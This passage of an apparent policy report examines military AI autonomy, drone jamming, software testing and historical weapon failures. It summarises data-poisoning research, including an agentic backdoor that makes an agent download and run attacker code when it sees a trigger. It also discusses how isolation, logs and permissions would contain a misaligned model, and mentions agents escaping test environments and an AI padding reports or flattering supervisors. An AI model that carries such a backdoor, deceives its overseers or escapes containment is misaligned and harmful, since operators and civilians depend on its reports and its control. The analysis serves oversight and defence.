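Wariness helps when an operator has time to check, a source of information that does not come from the machine, and permission to say no. The Tornado's attackers had the permission but little of the other two. A staff officer reviewing an AI's list of targets may have hours, which is a real advantage. But he may have nothing to check it against except a picture that the same software assembled. (AI-assisted targeting in recent wars has also cut the time available.)

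Distrust can also kill, and an operator who overrules machines at random is no safer than one who always obeys them. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgment.

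Operators also probably add little protection against a fault that testers missed. The West Point cadets gave more weight to an adviser when they heard that it had been thoroughly tested, and most operators have no better way to judge. If the testers were wrong, the operators would at first share their mistaken confidence. They may still catch obvious errors, but a misaligned system might not make any.

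After the F-18 was shot down, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, stopped further shootdowns by barring batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Patriot did not launch again during the war. The order did little harm because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop. But getting approval often takes longer than a missile takes to arrive, so against an enemy with hundreds of missiles left, the same order might have led to more deaths than it prevented.

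## Does fear of enemy spoofing, hacking and data poisoning limit autonomy or increase it?

The order that barred Patriot batteries from firing without approval could work only while the batteries were in contact with the people who gave approval. A capable enemy will try to cut that contact, or feed false information to the weapon and its crew. Armed forces plan for this threat, and it makes them suspicious of software and parts from sources they don't control. The threat also gives them a reason to build weapons that need no contact.

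### How an enemy can interfere

Jamming, the crudest method, floods a drone's radio frequencies with noise, so the drone can't receive commands and the pilot may lose its camera feed. Reuters reported in November 2025 that jammers had become ubiquitous on the front lines in Ukraine.

Spoofing means sending a machine a false signal that it accepts as real. In June 2012, at White Sands in New Mexico, researchers from the University of Texas sent a small helicopter drone imitation satellite-navigation signals that falsely showed it climbing. Although nothing on board had broken, the autopilot descended to compensate, and a safety pilot had to take over before the drone hit the ground. Military satellite signals are encrypted and much harder to imitate, though an enemy can still jam them.

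Soldiers may be able to fool image recognition without electronics. In his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who studies military technology, describes a trial by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers spent six days training a system to detect people by having Marines walk around in front of it. Eight Marines then tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. In Ukraine, Russian forces have tried zebra-like paint to disrupt AI targeting, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). Ukraine's defence ministry claims that its software can distinguish real equipment from decoys by combining shape, surface texture and heat.

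An enemy can also tamper with equipment before the buyer receives it. In September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded at almost the same time, killing at least 12 people. Israeli intelligence had hidden explosives in the pagers and sold them through front companies. Hezbollah had turned to pagers partly because it feared that Israel was tracking its members' phones.

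### Poisoned training data

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of public text, and anyone can publish text. An attacker who plants the right documents may be able to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model encounters a particular trigger.

Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested this assumption. A team mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns). Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents designed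 to make it write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training data. The models produced normal text when the trigger was absent, so an ordinary test could easily miss the backdoor.

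Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complicated behaviour. Further training on clean text slowly weakened another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. Anthropic thinks defenders have some advantage, because an attacker must choose the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the finished model. Getting documents into the training data may also be harder than writing them.

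A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested an attack closer to what a military would fear. They trained three small models on data that included 0.1 percent poisoned text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that issue commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run whatever program the attacker had put online. In one version, the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic". Such a path could occur naturally on Anthropic's machines, so the attacker would not need to plant anything there.

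The largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 percent of the tasks that contained this trigger. The smallest did so on 13.1 percent. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the largest agent did so on only 10.5 percent. Without a trigger, the agents produced the command in at most 0.06 percent of samples and did about as well as unpoisoned agents on ability tests.

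The poisoning rate of 0.1 percent that Hu and colleagues used is high. It amounted to about 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read, whereas Souly and colleagues needed about 420,000. But the attack still sometimes worked when Hu and colleagues cut the rate to 0.0005 percent, or roughly 500,000 tokens.

Neither team studied a military system. But in a memorandum signed in June 2026, President Trump told the armed forces to adapt commercial and open-source AI, and they could adopt a model that its developer trained on poisoned data. A long series of clean trials would not rule out a backdoor, because its trigger might never have come up in them.

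*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and safeguards, covers other defences, including removing suspicious data before training, reducing its influence during training and looking for signs of poisoning afterwards. The later methods require access to the model's internals, which a company may be reluctant to give a military customer.

### From fear to rules

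Under Directive 3000.09, weapons must have protection against tampering, go through repeated cyber testing and work as expected against "adaptive adversaries". Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original version, points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that testing and training once had to "ensure" this performance and now have to "provide sufficient confidence" in it. The newer wording is probably more realistic, since no test can ensure that a weapon will withstand an enemy who keeps inventing new attacks. It also leaves officials to decide how much confidence is enough.

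Red teams, specialists who attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses, do much of the cyber testing. GAO reported in 2018 that testers had found critical weaknesses in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they examined between 2012 and 2017. One two-person team broke into a system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Engineers did not always fix the weaknesses that testers found, and in one case they had corrected only one of the 20 problems from an earlier assessment.

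The White House memorandum tries to protect AI systems from foreign theft and manipulation while getting them to users faster, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). It gave officials 120 days to draft baseline security practices and standard testing methods for AI. It also told them to form partnerships with willing companies, which might include joint red-team exercises.

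Bans on foreign products have restricted systems more visibly. In August 2017 the Army ordered its units to stop using drones made by DJI, the Chinese company that dominated the market, because of concerns about cyber vulnerabilities. In December 2019 Congress passed a broader ban that stopped the whole Defense Department from using Chinese drones or drones with important Chinese parts, such as cameras and radios. American troops mostly went without some of the cheapest capable drones. In January 2025 the Navy told its personnel not to use the AI models of DeepSeek, another Chinese company, and Congress later ordered the Pentagon to remove them from its systems.

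These bans show that a military will give up useful technology without proof that it has misbehaved. But the bans depend on where a product comes from, so they would allow an American model whose aims nobody understands.

The Pentagon can also waive the bans quickly when they become inconvenient. In September 2022 it stopped accepting new F-35 fighters after learning that a magnet in a lubricant pump contained an alloy made in China. Officials concluded that the magnet posed no security risk, and about a month later the department's acquisition chief signed a waiver so deliveries could resume. The waiver was sensible, but it shows how short a delay can be when the military badly wants the product.

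Worries about the software itself may cause even less delay. In September 2025 the Army's chief technology officer wrote in an internal memo that a prototype battlefield network, developed by a team of companies including Anduril and Palantir, should be treated as "very high risk". The Army could not control who saw what on the network or verify that the software was secure. When the memo became public the next month, the Army said it had dealt with the problems, and soldiers kept using the prototype in exercises. The review seems to have improved the network without delaying it for long.

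### Jamming as a reason for autonomy

A pilot who expects to lose contact with a drone has good reason to want one that can complete a strike on its own. Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025) quotes a Ukrainian pilot on an AI-assisted strike from 20 kilometres away against what appeared to be a Russian tank. "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it", he said.

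CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* puts the success rate of drone strikes at about 10 to 20 percent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 percent with it. Some of that gain comes from making up for unskilled pilots rather than from defeating jammers, and the higher figure may count strikes that land within a "reasonable radius" rather than on an exact point. Even so, few commanders would reject an improvement of that size because of general unease about autonomy.

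Jamming was one of several reasons for the change. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) also lists faster decisions and less reliance on human operators. But the military news site Trench Art credits AI guidance with largely solving the jamming problem for Ukrainian drone units. The guidance spread among short-range drones in 2025 and among longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

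With most of this software, a person chooses the target. In a product that The Christian Science Monitor described in 2024, the pilot selects a target through the drone's camera and the drone flies the rest of the way itself. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* covers a video, intercepted by Russian forces, of a Ukrainian drone that locked on to its target and kept going after losing its signal.

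Russia has gone further. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that Ukraine shot down an autonomous version of the Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone. It had no antenna and no operator, so there was no link to jam, no radio signal to detect, and no way to call it back.

Jamming also hides evidence about how well autonomy works. An executive at the Ukrainian company behind the 2024 product told Reuters that the company could not always confirm strikes visually because of heavy electronic interference around valuable targets. He was certain of three destroyed tanks. The drones therefore operated most independently where it was hardest for their makers to find out what they had done.

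Each defence against interference also makes the system rely more on something else. A drone that navigates by matching its camera's view to a map no longer depends on satellite signals that an enemy can spoof, but it depends more on image recognition, which an enemy can fool with paint or decoys. Engineers then have to collect new battlefield images and update the software. Since the enemy controls part of what the cameras see, it could also use those images to poison the training data.

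Some drones avoid jamming without autonomy by trailing a thin fibre-optic cable that carries commands and video, so the operator keeps control throughout. A Ukrainian crew commander told the Pulitzer Center that electronic warfare "doesn't work on them", and that they can fly where radio-controlled drones can't. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag, so it suits an attack on a nearby trench better than one on a distant airfield. Still, the success of these drones suggests that many forces want a reliable connection more than a machine that makes its own decisions.

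### What should a drone do when its link fails?

Suppose a force flies 100 drone sorties and the link fails in 40 of them. It could program the drones to abort, to continue to a target the operator has already chosen, or to pick a target themselves if they don't have one.

Suppose also that 30 of the 40 failures happen after the operator has chosen a target, because the jammers sit close to what they protect. A drone with a working link hits a proper target 75 percent of the time and attacks something it shouldn't 1 percent of the time. For a drone that continues alone, those rates are 70 percent and 3 percent. For one that has to find its own target, they are 50 percent and 10 percent. These rates are invented so that the choices can be compared.

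| When the link fails, the drone... | Proper targets hit | Wrong targets attacked |
|---|---|---|
| aborts | 45 | 0.6 |
| continues to a chosen target, otherwise aborts | 66 | 1.5 |
| continues to a chosen target, otherwise picks one | 71 | 2.5 |

Letting the drones continue adds 21 hits and 0.9 mistaken attacks, or about 23 hits for each mistaken attack. Letting them also choose targets adds only 5 more hits and one more mistaken attack. A commander could get the same 5 hits by flying about eight more sorties with drones that continue only to chosen targets. If drones are cheap, flying the extra sorties looks like a much better choice.

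The result depends heavily on where the jamming begins. If the enemy gets longer-range jammers, 30 of the 40 failures might happen before the operator has chosen a target. Drones that can only continue toward a target the operator chose would then hit 52 proper targets, while drones that can also choose their own would hit 67. The drones that choose would attack 3.9 wrong targets, compared with 0.9 for the others, but the others would now need about 29 extra sorties to match their hits. An enemy can therefore make the riskiest option more tempting by jamming earlier, even though that option is no safer than before.

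The table leaves out the harm that aborting can do to soldiers under attack, who may have been counting on the strike. It also makes the 10 percent error rate look more certain than it would be in a war, where an operator who loses the link may never find out what the drone attacked.

In 2012, the US Department of Defense's original Directive 3000.09 required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform not select new targets by itself when communications failed. The 2023 version no longer states this requirement, although its definitions have much the same effect. Of the three options, only letting the drone choose its own target would normally require senior review, so the rules give designers a reason to prefer the option that also does better in the first example.

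### Do defences against an enemy contain a misaligned AI?

A military that expects hackers, spies and sabotaged equipment might seem well prepared for an AI with the wrong aims. Good security staff assume an intruder may already be inside the network and try to limit what he can do there. Many of those limits also apply if the intruder is the AI.

Of the defenses against enemy attack, isolation is the most useful against faulty training too. A network with no outside connection makes it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere or reach other systems, whether an enemy hijacked it or its training went wrong. Isolation has to be strong, since agents have already escaped from test environments. It also has to last, but Army Cyber Command already plans to loosen its agents' limits. The June memorandum orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to set up exchanges of AI data and models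 "accessible across multiple enclaves", meaning separately protected networks. Sharing a model could put the same hidden fault on all of these networks, even if they stay separate.

Limited permissions also restrict the harm an agent can do, whatever its motive. An agent that can read supply records but not issue orders can't issue harmful ones, though it could still mislead the officer who issues them. This protection weakens as the agent proves useful and its users get tired of approving every step.

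Logs help if the AI can't alter them and somebody reads them. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, a log would have shown the malicious command, although perhaps only after the agent had run it. Logs are less useful against harm that resembles ordinary work. If a supply AI padded its readiness reports, for example, each entry might seem routine.

Other defences are designed for threats from outside the model. A digital signature proves that the software on a drone is what the developer delivered, and anti-tamper hardware keeps it that way. If the developer delivered a misaligned model, both will protect that model. Encryption stops an enemy from giving the model orders but doesn't change the aims it already has. Bans on foreign suppliers don't help if an American company accidentally trains the wrong aims into a model.

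Poisoning falls somewhere in between, because a model with a backdoor is one that an enemy has deliberately misaligned. Methods that examine a model's internal workings for hidden behaviour might also help against accidental misalignment. Filtering the training data is less likely to help, because a backdoor can be traced to planted documents, but an AI may learn from ordinary feedback to please its supervisors instead of telling them the truth.

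The June memorandum partly recognises that threats can come from the AI system itself. It requires military AI to be "steerable", which it defines as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives. But its definition of incident response, the work of detecting and repairing problems, gives only "technical malfunctions and adversarial attacks" as examples. Investigators who expect one of these may fix a bug or block an intruder and miss the possibility that the model did what it had learned in training.

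Some protections against an enemy could make a misaligned AI harder to stop. An enemy can't jam the radio link of a drone that has no antenna, but the drone's own side can't send it orders either. The memorandum also requires that no company or adversary be able to disable or substantially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This is meant to keep a supplier, or a hacker in the supplier's network, from switching off a system in the middle of a battle. But The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that the restriction applies even when the company has safety concerns. If a developer found out after delivery that its model had learned a dangerous aim, it could warn the Pentagon but could not shut the model down itself.

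## Can testing keep up with software that keeps changing?

Engineers have to change a drone's software so that it can tell real targets from the enemy's latest decoys, and the version they send to the front is then not the one testers examined. The Sergeant York's evaluators could argue over 51 trials for weeks, but if a team releases new software every Monday, its testers have only seven days to examine each version before the next one replaces it.

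### Two ways to approve software

With a frozen baseline, testers examine one version of the software, officials approve it, and troops use it unchanged until a successor has gone through the same steps, which may take years. The approval covers a particular set of files, so an officer can check whether a drone is running the version that passed.

With continuous delivery, developers release small changes all the time. Each change goes through a pipeline that automatically builds the software, runs many checks and blocks the release if any fail. Officials approve the pipeline and the people who run it instead of examining each release. In a draft list of dos and don'ts for software, the Defense Innovation Board (2018), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, favoured automated testing and new versions every few weeks over certification by operational testers before deployment.

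The Pentagon's main route for continuous delivery is the Software Acquisition Pathway, set out in the Department of Defense's *Operation of the Software Acquisition Pathway* (2020). One branch covers applications that run on commercial hardware or in the cloud, and the other covers software embedded in weapons and other military equipment. In planning, a team agrees with future users on how they will take part and gets a test strategy approved, before it builds and releases the software. Within a year of first committing money, the team must show that the software is useful in operations, and it must deliver something new at least once a year after that. The department encourages faster releases, though embedded software has to fit the schedule of the weapon that carries it.

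Teams on this pathway still have to test their software. The usual standards for safety-critical software apply, and the operational test office has the final say on the test strategy of any programme it oversees. But the department wants tests automated as far as practicable, encourages testing organisations to reuse each other's results, and delegates decisions to the lowest practicable level. A programme on the pathway doesn't count as a major defence programme, however much it costs.

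Software also needs permission to run on military networks. Traditionally, an official grants an "authority to operate" after reviewing documents that describe a system at one moment. The Department of Defense's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* describes the newer alternative, in which assessors judge the developers' platform, processes and skills. A team can apply only if it already has an ordinary authorisation with no findings rated "High" or "Very High". The team needs live monitoring with agreed alarm thresholds, and outside specialists must try to break in, first within 90 days and then every year. Once approved, the team can release updates without asking each time. If monitoring detects something beyond the thresholds, the department's chief information security officer can revoke the permission.

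This probably provides better security than a file of documents that starts going out of date once it is signed. But the three competencies assessors look for (continuous monitoring, active cyber defence and a secure software supply chain) all concern cybersecurity. A drone's image recogniser could start confusing buses with armoured vehicles without setting off an alarm designed to detect intruders.

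### Why retraining is different

In ordinary software, engineers can often trace which functions depend on a changed line of code and retest those, but they can't do this with a neural network. Training it on pictures of tanks in snow adjusts many of the same numbers it uses to recognise tanks in dust, so it may get better at one and worse at the other, and nobody can tell from the new numbers which scenes are affected. Evidence about the old version is still useful because the two versions usually behave alike in most situations, but testers can't say in advance where they differ.

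A network that passed its tests on a laboratory computer may behave differently once engineers have shrunk it to fit a drone's chip. In its manual on operational testing of AI, the Department of Defense asks evaluators to consider the effects of compressing or converting a model for a different platform.

The manual, issued in December 2024, also requires operational testing to keep pace with the model's development, but the requirement does not itself provide the ranges or staff to do so. Sixteen months earlier, Beyrodt (2023), a test design director, wrote in *Test Design Policies and Practices* that continuous operational testing of a system with AI "is not executable". He expected testers to examine the capability on delivery and check for new faults in later trials.

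### The arithmetic of weekly releases

It takes about 300 clean trials to show that the Army's imaginary tank-hunting drone attacks the wrong vehicle in fewer than 1 percent of runs. If the Army releases a version every week and tests each from scratch, it needs 15,600 trials a year. At half an hour each, those trials would keep nearly four test ranges busy for 40 hours a week. If each trial destroys a drone, the Army also needs 15,600 drones a year. No army would do this, so the Army has to choose a shortcut.

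| Approach to weekly releases | Live trials a year | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Test every version from scratch | 15,600 | The trials resemble real use |
| Run nine in ten trials in a simulator | 1,560 | Faults that appear in flight also appear in the simulator |
| Pool the past year's trials of all versions | About 300 | Updates leave the failure rate unchanged |
| Pool them, but cut the weight of older trials by a tenth each week | 1,560 | Evidence goes stale at about that rate |
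| Test from scratch once a quarter and rerun stored cases in between | 1,200 | The stored cases expose whatever an update breaks |

With the simulator, the Army still flies 30 real trials of each version. Suppose the simulator can't reproduce glare off wet metal, which confuses the drone. Then only the real flights could reveal the problem, and even if all 30 succeeded, the true failure rate could plausibly be almost 10 percent.

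Pooling needs even fewer flights, about six a week. But if one update makes the drone attack the wrong vehicle in a tenth of its runs, that version has a 53 percent chance of passing its own six trials and reaching the troops. If the fault stays in later versions, testers have a 92 percent chance of seeing it within four weeks. That may be tolerable for a fault that does limited damage before somebody withdraws the update, but it helps little if the first mistake is a disaster.

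Regression tests rerun stored cases to check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. A computer can run thousands of recorded scenes through a new version overnight, at almost no cost. These tests are good at catching old mistakes that return, but they can't include a situation that nobody has recorded. They also become less informative with reuse. If developers keep whichever version scores best, then after 50 releases they have in effect selected software for passing those scenes, even if they have never looked at them. The Pentagon's manual partly addresses this by having testers enlarge their hidden test set over time.

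### Retesting under Directive 3000.09

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 applies its testing rules to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons however the department buys them, so a weapons team can't avoid retesting by choosing the fast pathway. After a weapon's initial operational test, any further change must be tested to ensure that it hasn't degraded critical safety features. Under the directive, testers should use automated tools, including simulation, whenever feasible.

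They must also look for new "operating states", which describe what the system is doing. The Army's drone might have states for flying to its area, searching, tracking a tank, attacking and returning. If engineers add a state in which it waits beside a road, the operational test office can order tests designed for that state. If engineers change which states can follow one another, such as by letting the drone go straight from searching to attacking, testers may have to repeat the operational test of the whole system.

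These rules suit software whose designers listed its possible states. Retraining the image recogniser can change what the drone attacks without adding a state or altering the permitted moves between states, so it doesn't clearly trigger the most thorough kind of retest. A careful tester could still demand new trials, because the directive calls for appropriate testing of every change and for monitoring to spot when more is needed.

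The same directive treats slow updates as a hazard and requires testers to confirm that a weapon's autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data".

A frozen system keeps its known faults until the next version, and an enemy who discovers them can exploit them until then. Patriot, for example, went to war in 2003 with a friend-or-foe signal that had performed badly in many exercises. If a new pattern of paint hides tanks from a drone, and careful testing of the fix takes a year, the enemy can keep hiding tanks for that year.

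Suppose a known fault makes one of a force's drones attack the wrong vehicle each day. Engineers have a patch, but testing it takes 30 days, which means 30 more mistaken attacks. Installing it untested carries a 5 percent chance of introducing a worse fault that causes ten mistaken attacks a day. If the force would take ten days to notice the new fault, rushing the patch causes five mistaken attacks on average, compared with 30 from waiting. If noticing would take 60 days, the averages are equal, and if it would take longer, waiting is better. These numbers are invented, and the force could also ground the drones, though a commander in the middle of a battle may not be willing to.

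The case for fast updates depends heavily on how soon a force learns what its weapons are hitting. Heavy jamming, one of the main reasons to want those updates, can delay that knowledge.

### Does the fast pathway suit AI?

In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) studied whether the Software Acquisition Pathway and related guidance give a programme office enough direction. They took two imaginary programmes through the planning phase, one for an AI that combines imagery, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator, and the other for conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights. Comparing the two helped separate problems with AI from problems that any software would have.

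They examined five concerns for each programme and graded the guidance as explicit, partial or absent. The guidance was generally sufficient for the flight planner. For the targeting AI, only the guidance on testing was explicit, and even that depended on supplementary documents from the Pentagon's AI office. A programme office that didn't know about those documents might test the AI as if it always gave the same output for the same input.

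The other four areas were partial:

- Data. Plans need not specify where training data came from or how good its labels are.
- Cybersecurity and traceability. Nobody has to link each release to the exact data and model behind it, so investigators might be unable to tell whether a bad target came from a bug, poisoned data or a compromised model.
- Maintenance after fielding. There are no clear triggers for retraining a model or seeking a new authorisation when its performance drifts.
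- Human oversight. The pathway has no fixed step for verifying that an operator can really supervise and override the system.

Lugo and Davis warn that the missing triggers could cause "procedural flattening", in which a team treats a major change to a model as an ordinary software update. The drone's new image recogniser would then get the same review as a corrected spelling mistake on the operator's screen.

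One person did all the grading in the study, though he or she had direct experience of defence acquisition. The study assessed documents rather than real programmes, whose staff may do better or worse than their guidance. Its list of principal documents also leaves out the operational test office's 2024 manual, in which the office asks programmes for criteria that trigger new tests. This request somewhat weakens the finding about maintenance, but each programme sets its own criteria.

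### New commercial models within 30 days

Hegseth set a much faster pace for commercial AI in a memorandum of January 9, 2026. In it, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, orders its AI office to arrange for suppliers' latest models to reach users "within 30 days of public release". This is to be a "primary procurement criterion" for future model purchases. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) contrasts the target with the 18 months Microsoft took to make GPT-4 available in its top-secret government cloud.

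Hegseth argues that troops should not have to work with models that are months or years old. A newer model may also be safer in some ways, such as being better at resisting instructions hidden in a web page. Keeping an old model in service because it passed a test in 2024 would preserve weaknesses that its maker has since fixed.

But a new commercial model replaces the whole network at once, a bigger change than retraining on extra pictures. Staff who have spent months learning where the old model goes wrong have to start again. The 30 days must cover security approval, installation and any testing. The same memorandum lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to be removed. Testers also have no settled procedure to follow, because the Pentagon's main operational manual for AI excludes generative models.

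If a supplier releases a new model every two months and the department meets its target each time, troops will use each model for about two months. A three-month field study of a model's performance would end after its replacement had arrived. A bad summary of a personnel rule is a nuisance, but the memorandum also includes plans for AI agents in work where errors could be much more serious, extending to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

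### When AI writes the software

AI can also speed up software changes by writing code. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on September 8, encourages this use of AI. It covers nearly all the department's software, including software inside weapons, and makes the Software Acquisition Pathway the preferred way to buy it. Teams are to treat testing and security scans as "continuous activities, not final gates".

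The Pentagon's rules class AI-written code as "unverified input", and a human must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that developers remain fully accountable for the result. Teams must also review tests that an AI has written. This is sensible because an AI that misunderstands a requirement may write faulty code and then a test that the faulty code passes.

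It is less clear that reviewers can keep up. Suppose a developer can read 200 lines an hour carefully enough to find a subtle error, and an AI agent produces 20,000 lines a week. Reading them all would take the developer 100 hours. The instruction lets teams match the depth of review to the risk, but someone must first identify the critical parts.

The instruction partly fills the gaps that Lugo and Davis found three months earlier. Programmes must set measurable benchmarks for each AI capability, meet them before deployment and keep monitoring them in use. They must record the models and important datasets used to generate or test software. They must also plan periodic cyber tests by independent government testers, however much they automate. But the instruction sets no score at which someone must withdraw or retrain a model that is getting worse.

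### Who can still say no?

A frozen baseline gives an official a clear point at which to refuse a system. Defenders of continuous delivery can fairly reply that officials often don't refuse, as when the Army approved its new light vehicle a month after news that testers had found it unsuitable. An automated check blocks a failing release every time, even if a general wants it released, so a good pipeline may block releases more often than a committee does.

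However, the pipeline can only check what somebody thought to measure, and whoever sets the pass mark can lower it. Standards can also slip without anyone deciding to lower them. If the check allows each weekly release to have an error rate up to 2 percent higher than the last one's, the rate could nearly triple in a year without any release failing. Developers can prevent this by also comparing every release with a fixed earlier version, which partly restores the frozen baseline.

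Under continuous authority to operate, new software versions keep entering service unless an official intervenes, whereas the older system kept each version out until an official signed for it. A commander or programme manager could still halt updates because a model's judgment had become worse, but the standing alarms and the power to revoke permission are built around cybersecurity.

A programme could combine the two approaches. The Army might freeze the drone's image recogniser and the limits on where it can attack, test new versions of both from scratch four times a year, and update the maps and operator's display every week. Most fixes would arrive quickly, and an official would still have to approve the changes most likely to kill the wrong people. But urgent fixes to the recogniser would have to wait or get an exception. Someone would also have to decide which changes belonged in which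 group, and that may well be the programme manager, who is responsible for releasing the software on time.

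## What have real wars done to testing and restraint?

An official who holds back a weapon in wartime knows that soldiers may die while he waits for test results. Five cases, from a torpedo of 1941 to the US war with Iran in 2026, show what armed forces have done under that pressure. Each case covers which checks they skipped, who decided, what failed and how fast anyone corrected it. The cases are skewed towards failures, because rushed weapons that fail attract more investigators than those that work. In 2007, for example, the Pentagon ordered thousands of MRAPs, trucks built to survive mines, while it was still testing them, and they protected crews from roadside bombs far better than Humvees had.

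### The Mark 14 torpedo

American submarines went to war in December 1941 with a torpedo the Navy had barely tested. Each Mark 14 cost about $10,000, a large sum between the wars, so the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance did not want to blow many up. *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011) reports that the bureau declared the design a success after two live shots, one of which failed. The torpedo had a secret magnetic exploder, meant to set off the warhead underneath a ship, where the blast could break the keel.

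During the first weeks of fighting in the Philippines, submarines fired at least 96 Mark 14 torpedoes in 45 attacks and sank three ships. Captains complained that the torpedoes ran too deep or hit without exploding. The bureau sent a team of experts to Pearl Harbor in January 1942. A staff officer there recalled that the team's leader pointed out no faults in the crews' procedures but then blamed the crews in his report.

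Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in Western Australia, took the complaints seriously. In June 1942 he had his crews fire torpedoes at moored fishing nets, and the holes showed that the torpedoes ran an average of 11 feet deeper than their settings. This was the first controlled test since 1926, although crews had already fired more than 800 torpedoes in combat. The bureau replied that Lockwood had balanced the torpedoes wrongly. He repeated the test with the same result, and on August 1 the Navy's torpedo station admitted that the depth control was faulty.

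Correcting the torpedoes' depth did not lead to many more sinkings, because the magnetic exploder was also unreliable. Its designers had not understood how much the earth's magnetic field varies from place to place, and in some seas the exploder went off as soon as it was armed. In June 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered crews to disconnect it. Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, who had helped to develop it and now commanded submarines in Australia, refused to disconnect it until the head of the Navy ordered him to.

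Crews then had to rely on the ordinary contact exploder, which was faulty too. In July 1943 the submarine *Tinosa* crippled a Japanese tanker and fired 12 more torpedoes at it one by one, and none exploded. Her captain took his last torpedo home as evidence. Lockwood, by now in Hawaii, had torpedoes fired at underwater cliffs until one failed, and a diver recovered it. The Navy found that the best-aimed shots had been the most likely to fail, because a square hit crushed part of the firing mechanism, while a glancing blow usually set it off.

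The Navy had a working torpedo by October 1943. Matthews puts the delay at 21 months and blames it partly on each fault hiding the next. But the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 008* says that numerous problems with American torpedoes lasted into 1944. It also ranks the bureau's attempts to shift blame among the worst in the Navy's history. In early 1944 the bureau's chief, Admiral Blandy, ordered the bureau never again to adopt a torpedo before testing it in conditions as close as possible to battle.

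### The M16 rifle

The M16 was tested far more than the Mark 14, but few of the tests resembled conditions in Vietnam. The U.S. Army's *Report of the M16 Rifle Review Panel* (1968), an internal investigation, counted about 250 tests, just two of them in the tropics, the only climate where troops had used the rifle in combat. The Army had treated the M16 as a special-purpose weapon until 1965, when American troops took on combat missions in Vietnam and wanted more firepower. The panel admitted that this demand "left insufficient time to conduct a thorough testing and evaluation program".

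Meanwhile the Army had changed the rifle's ammunition. The early cartridges used a Du Pont powder, but Du Pont said it could not mass-produce it to the required specification. In 1964 the Army approved alternatives, including a "ball" powder from Olin Mathieson that went into most of the ammunition. Testers did not check how fast the rifle would fire with the new powders. Ball powder made it fire faster, which put more strain on the mechanism. Also in 1964, the Army gave Colt, the manufacturer, a waiver to deliver rifles that fired up to 900 rounds a minute.

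In Vietnam many of the rifles jammed. In the worst fault, the rifle failed to pull the spent cartridge out of the chamber, and the soldier couldn't fire until he cleared it. Chambers without chrome plating corroded quickly in the humidity. According to HistoryNet, troops received no cleaning instructions until mid-1967 and no cleaning kits designed for the rifle.

An Air Force test in February 1966 confirmed that ball powder raised the M16's rate of fire and that malfunctions were more common at higher rates. The next month Colt proposed a new buffer, a part that helps control the mechanism's speed, but it did not appear in new rifles until December. In 1967 a congressional subcommittee investigated and wrote that the failure to correct the ammunition "borders on criminal negligence". Time reported that the Pentagon had ordered modifications to all the services' M16s, including about 135,000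 in Vietnam.

The repairs were rushed as well. The Army approved chrome-plated chambers in May 1967 without testing them itself, although the Air Force had tried six. The Army had sent 12 rifles with the new chamber to Vietnam for evaluation, but a technical team could find only two of them and learned nothing useful. Ammunition plants had also started loading a new Du Pont powder. A January 1968 test in Panama showed that this powder contributed to malfunctions too, and the Pentagon suspended its use in ordinary cartridges.

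Soldiers knew within minutes that a rifle had jammed, but the Army needed years of further tests to work out how the powder, the chamber, the buffer and poor cleaning had each contributed.

### Drones in Ukraine

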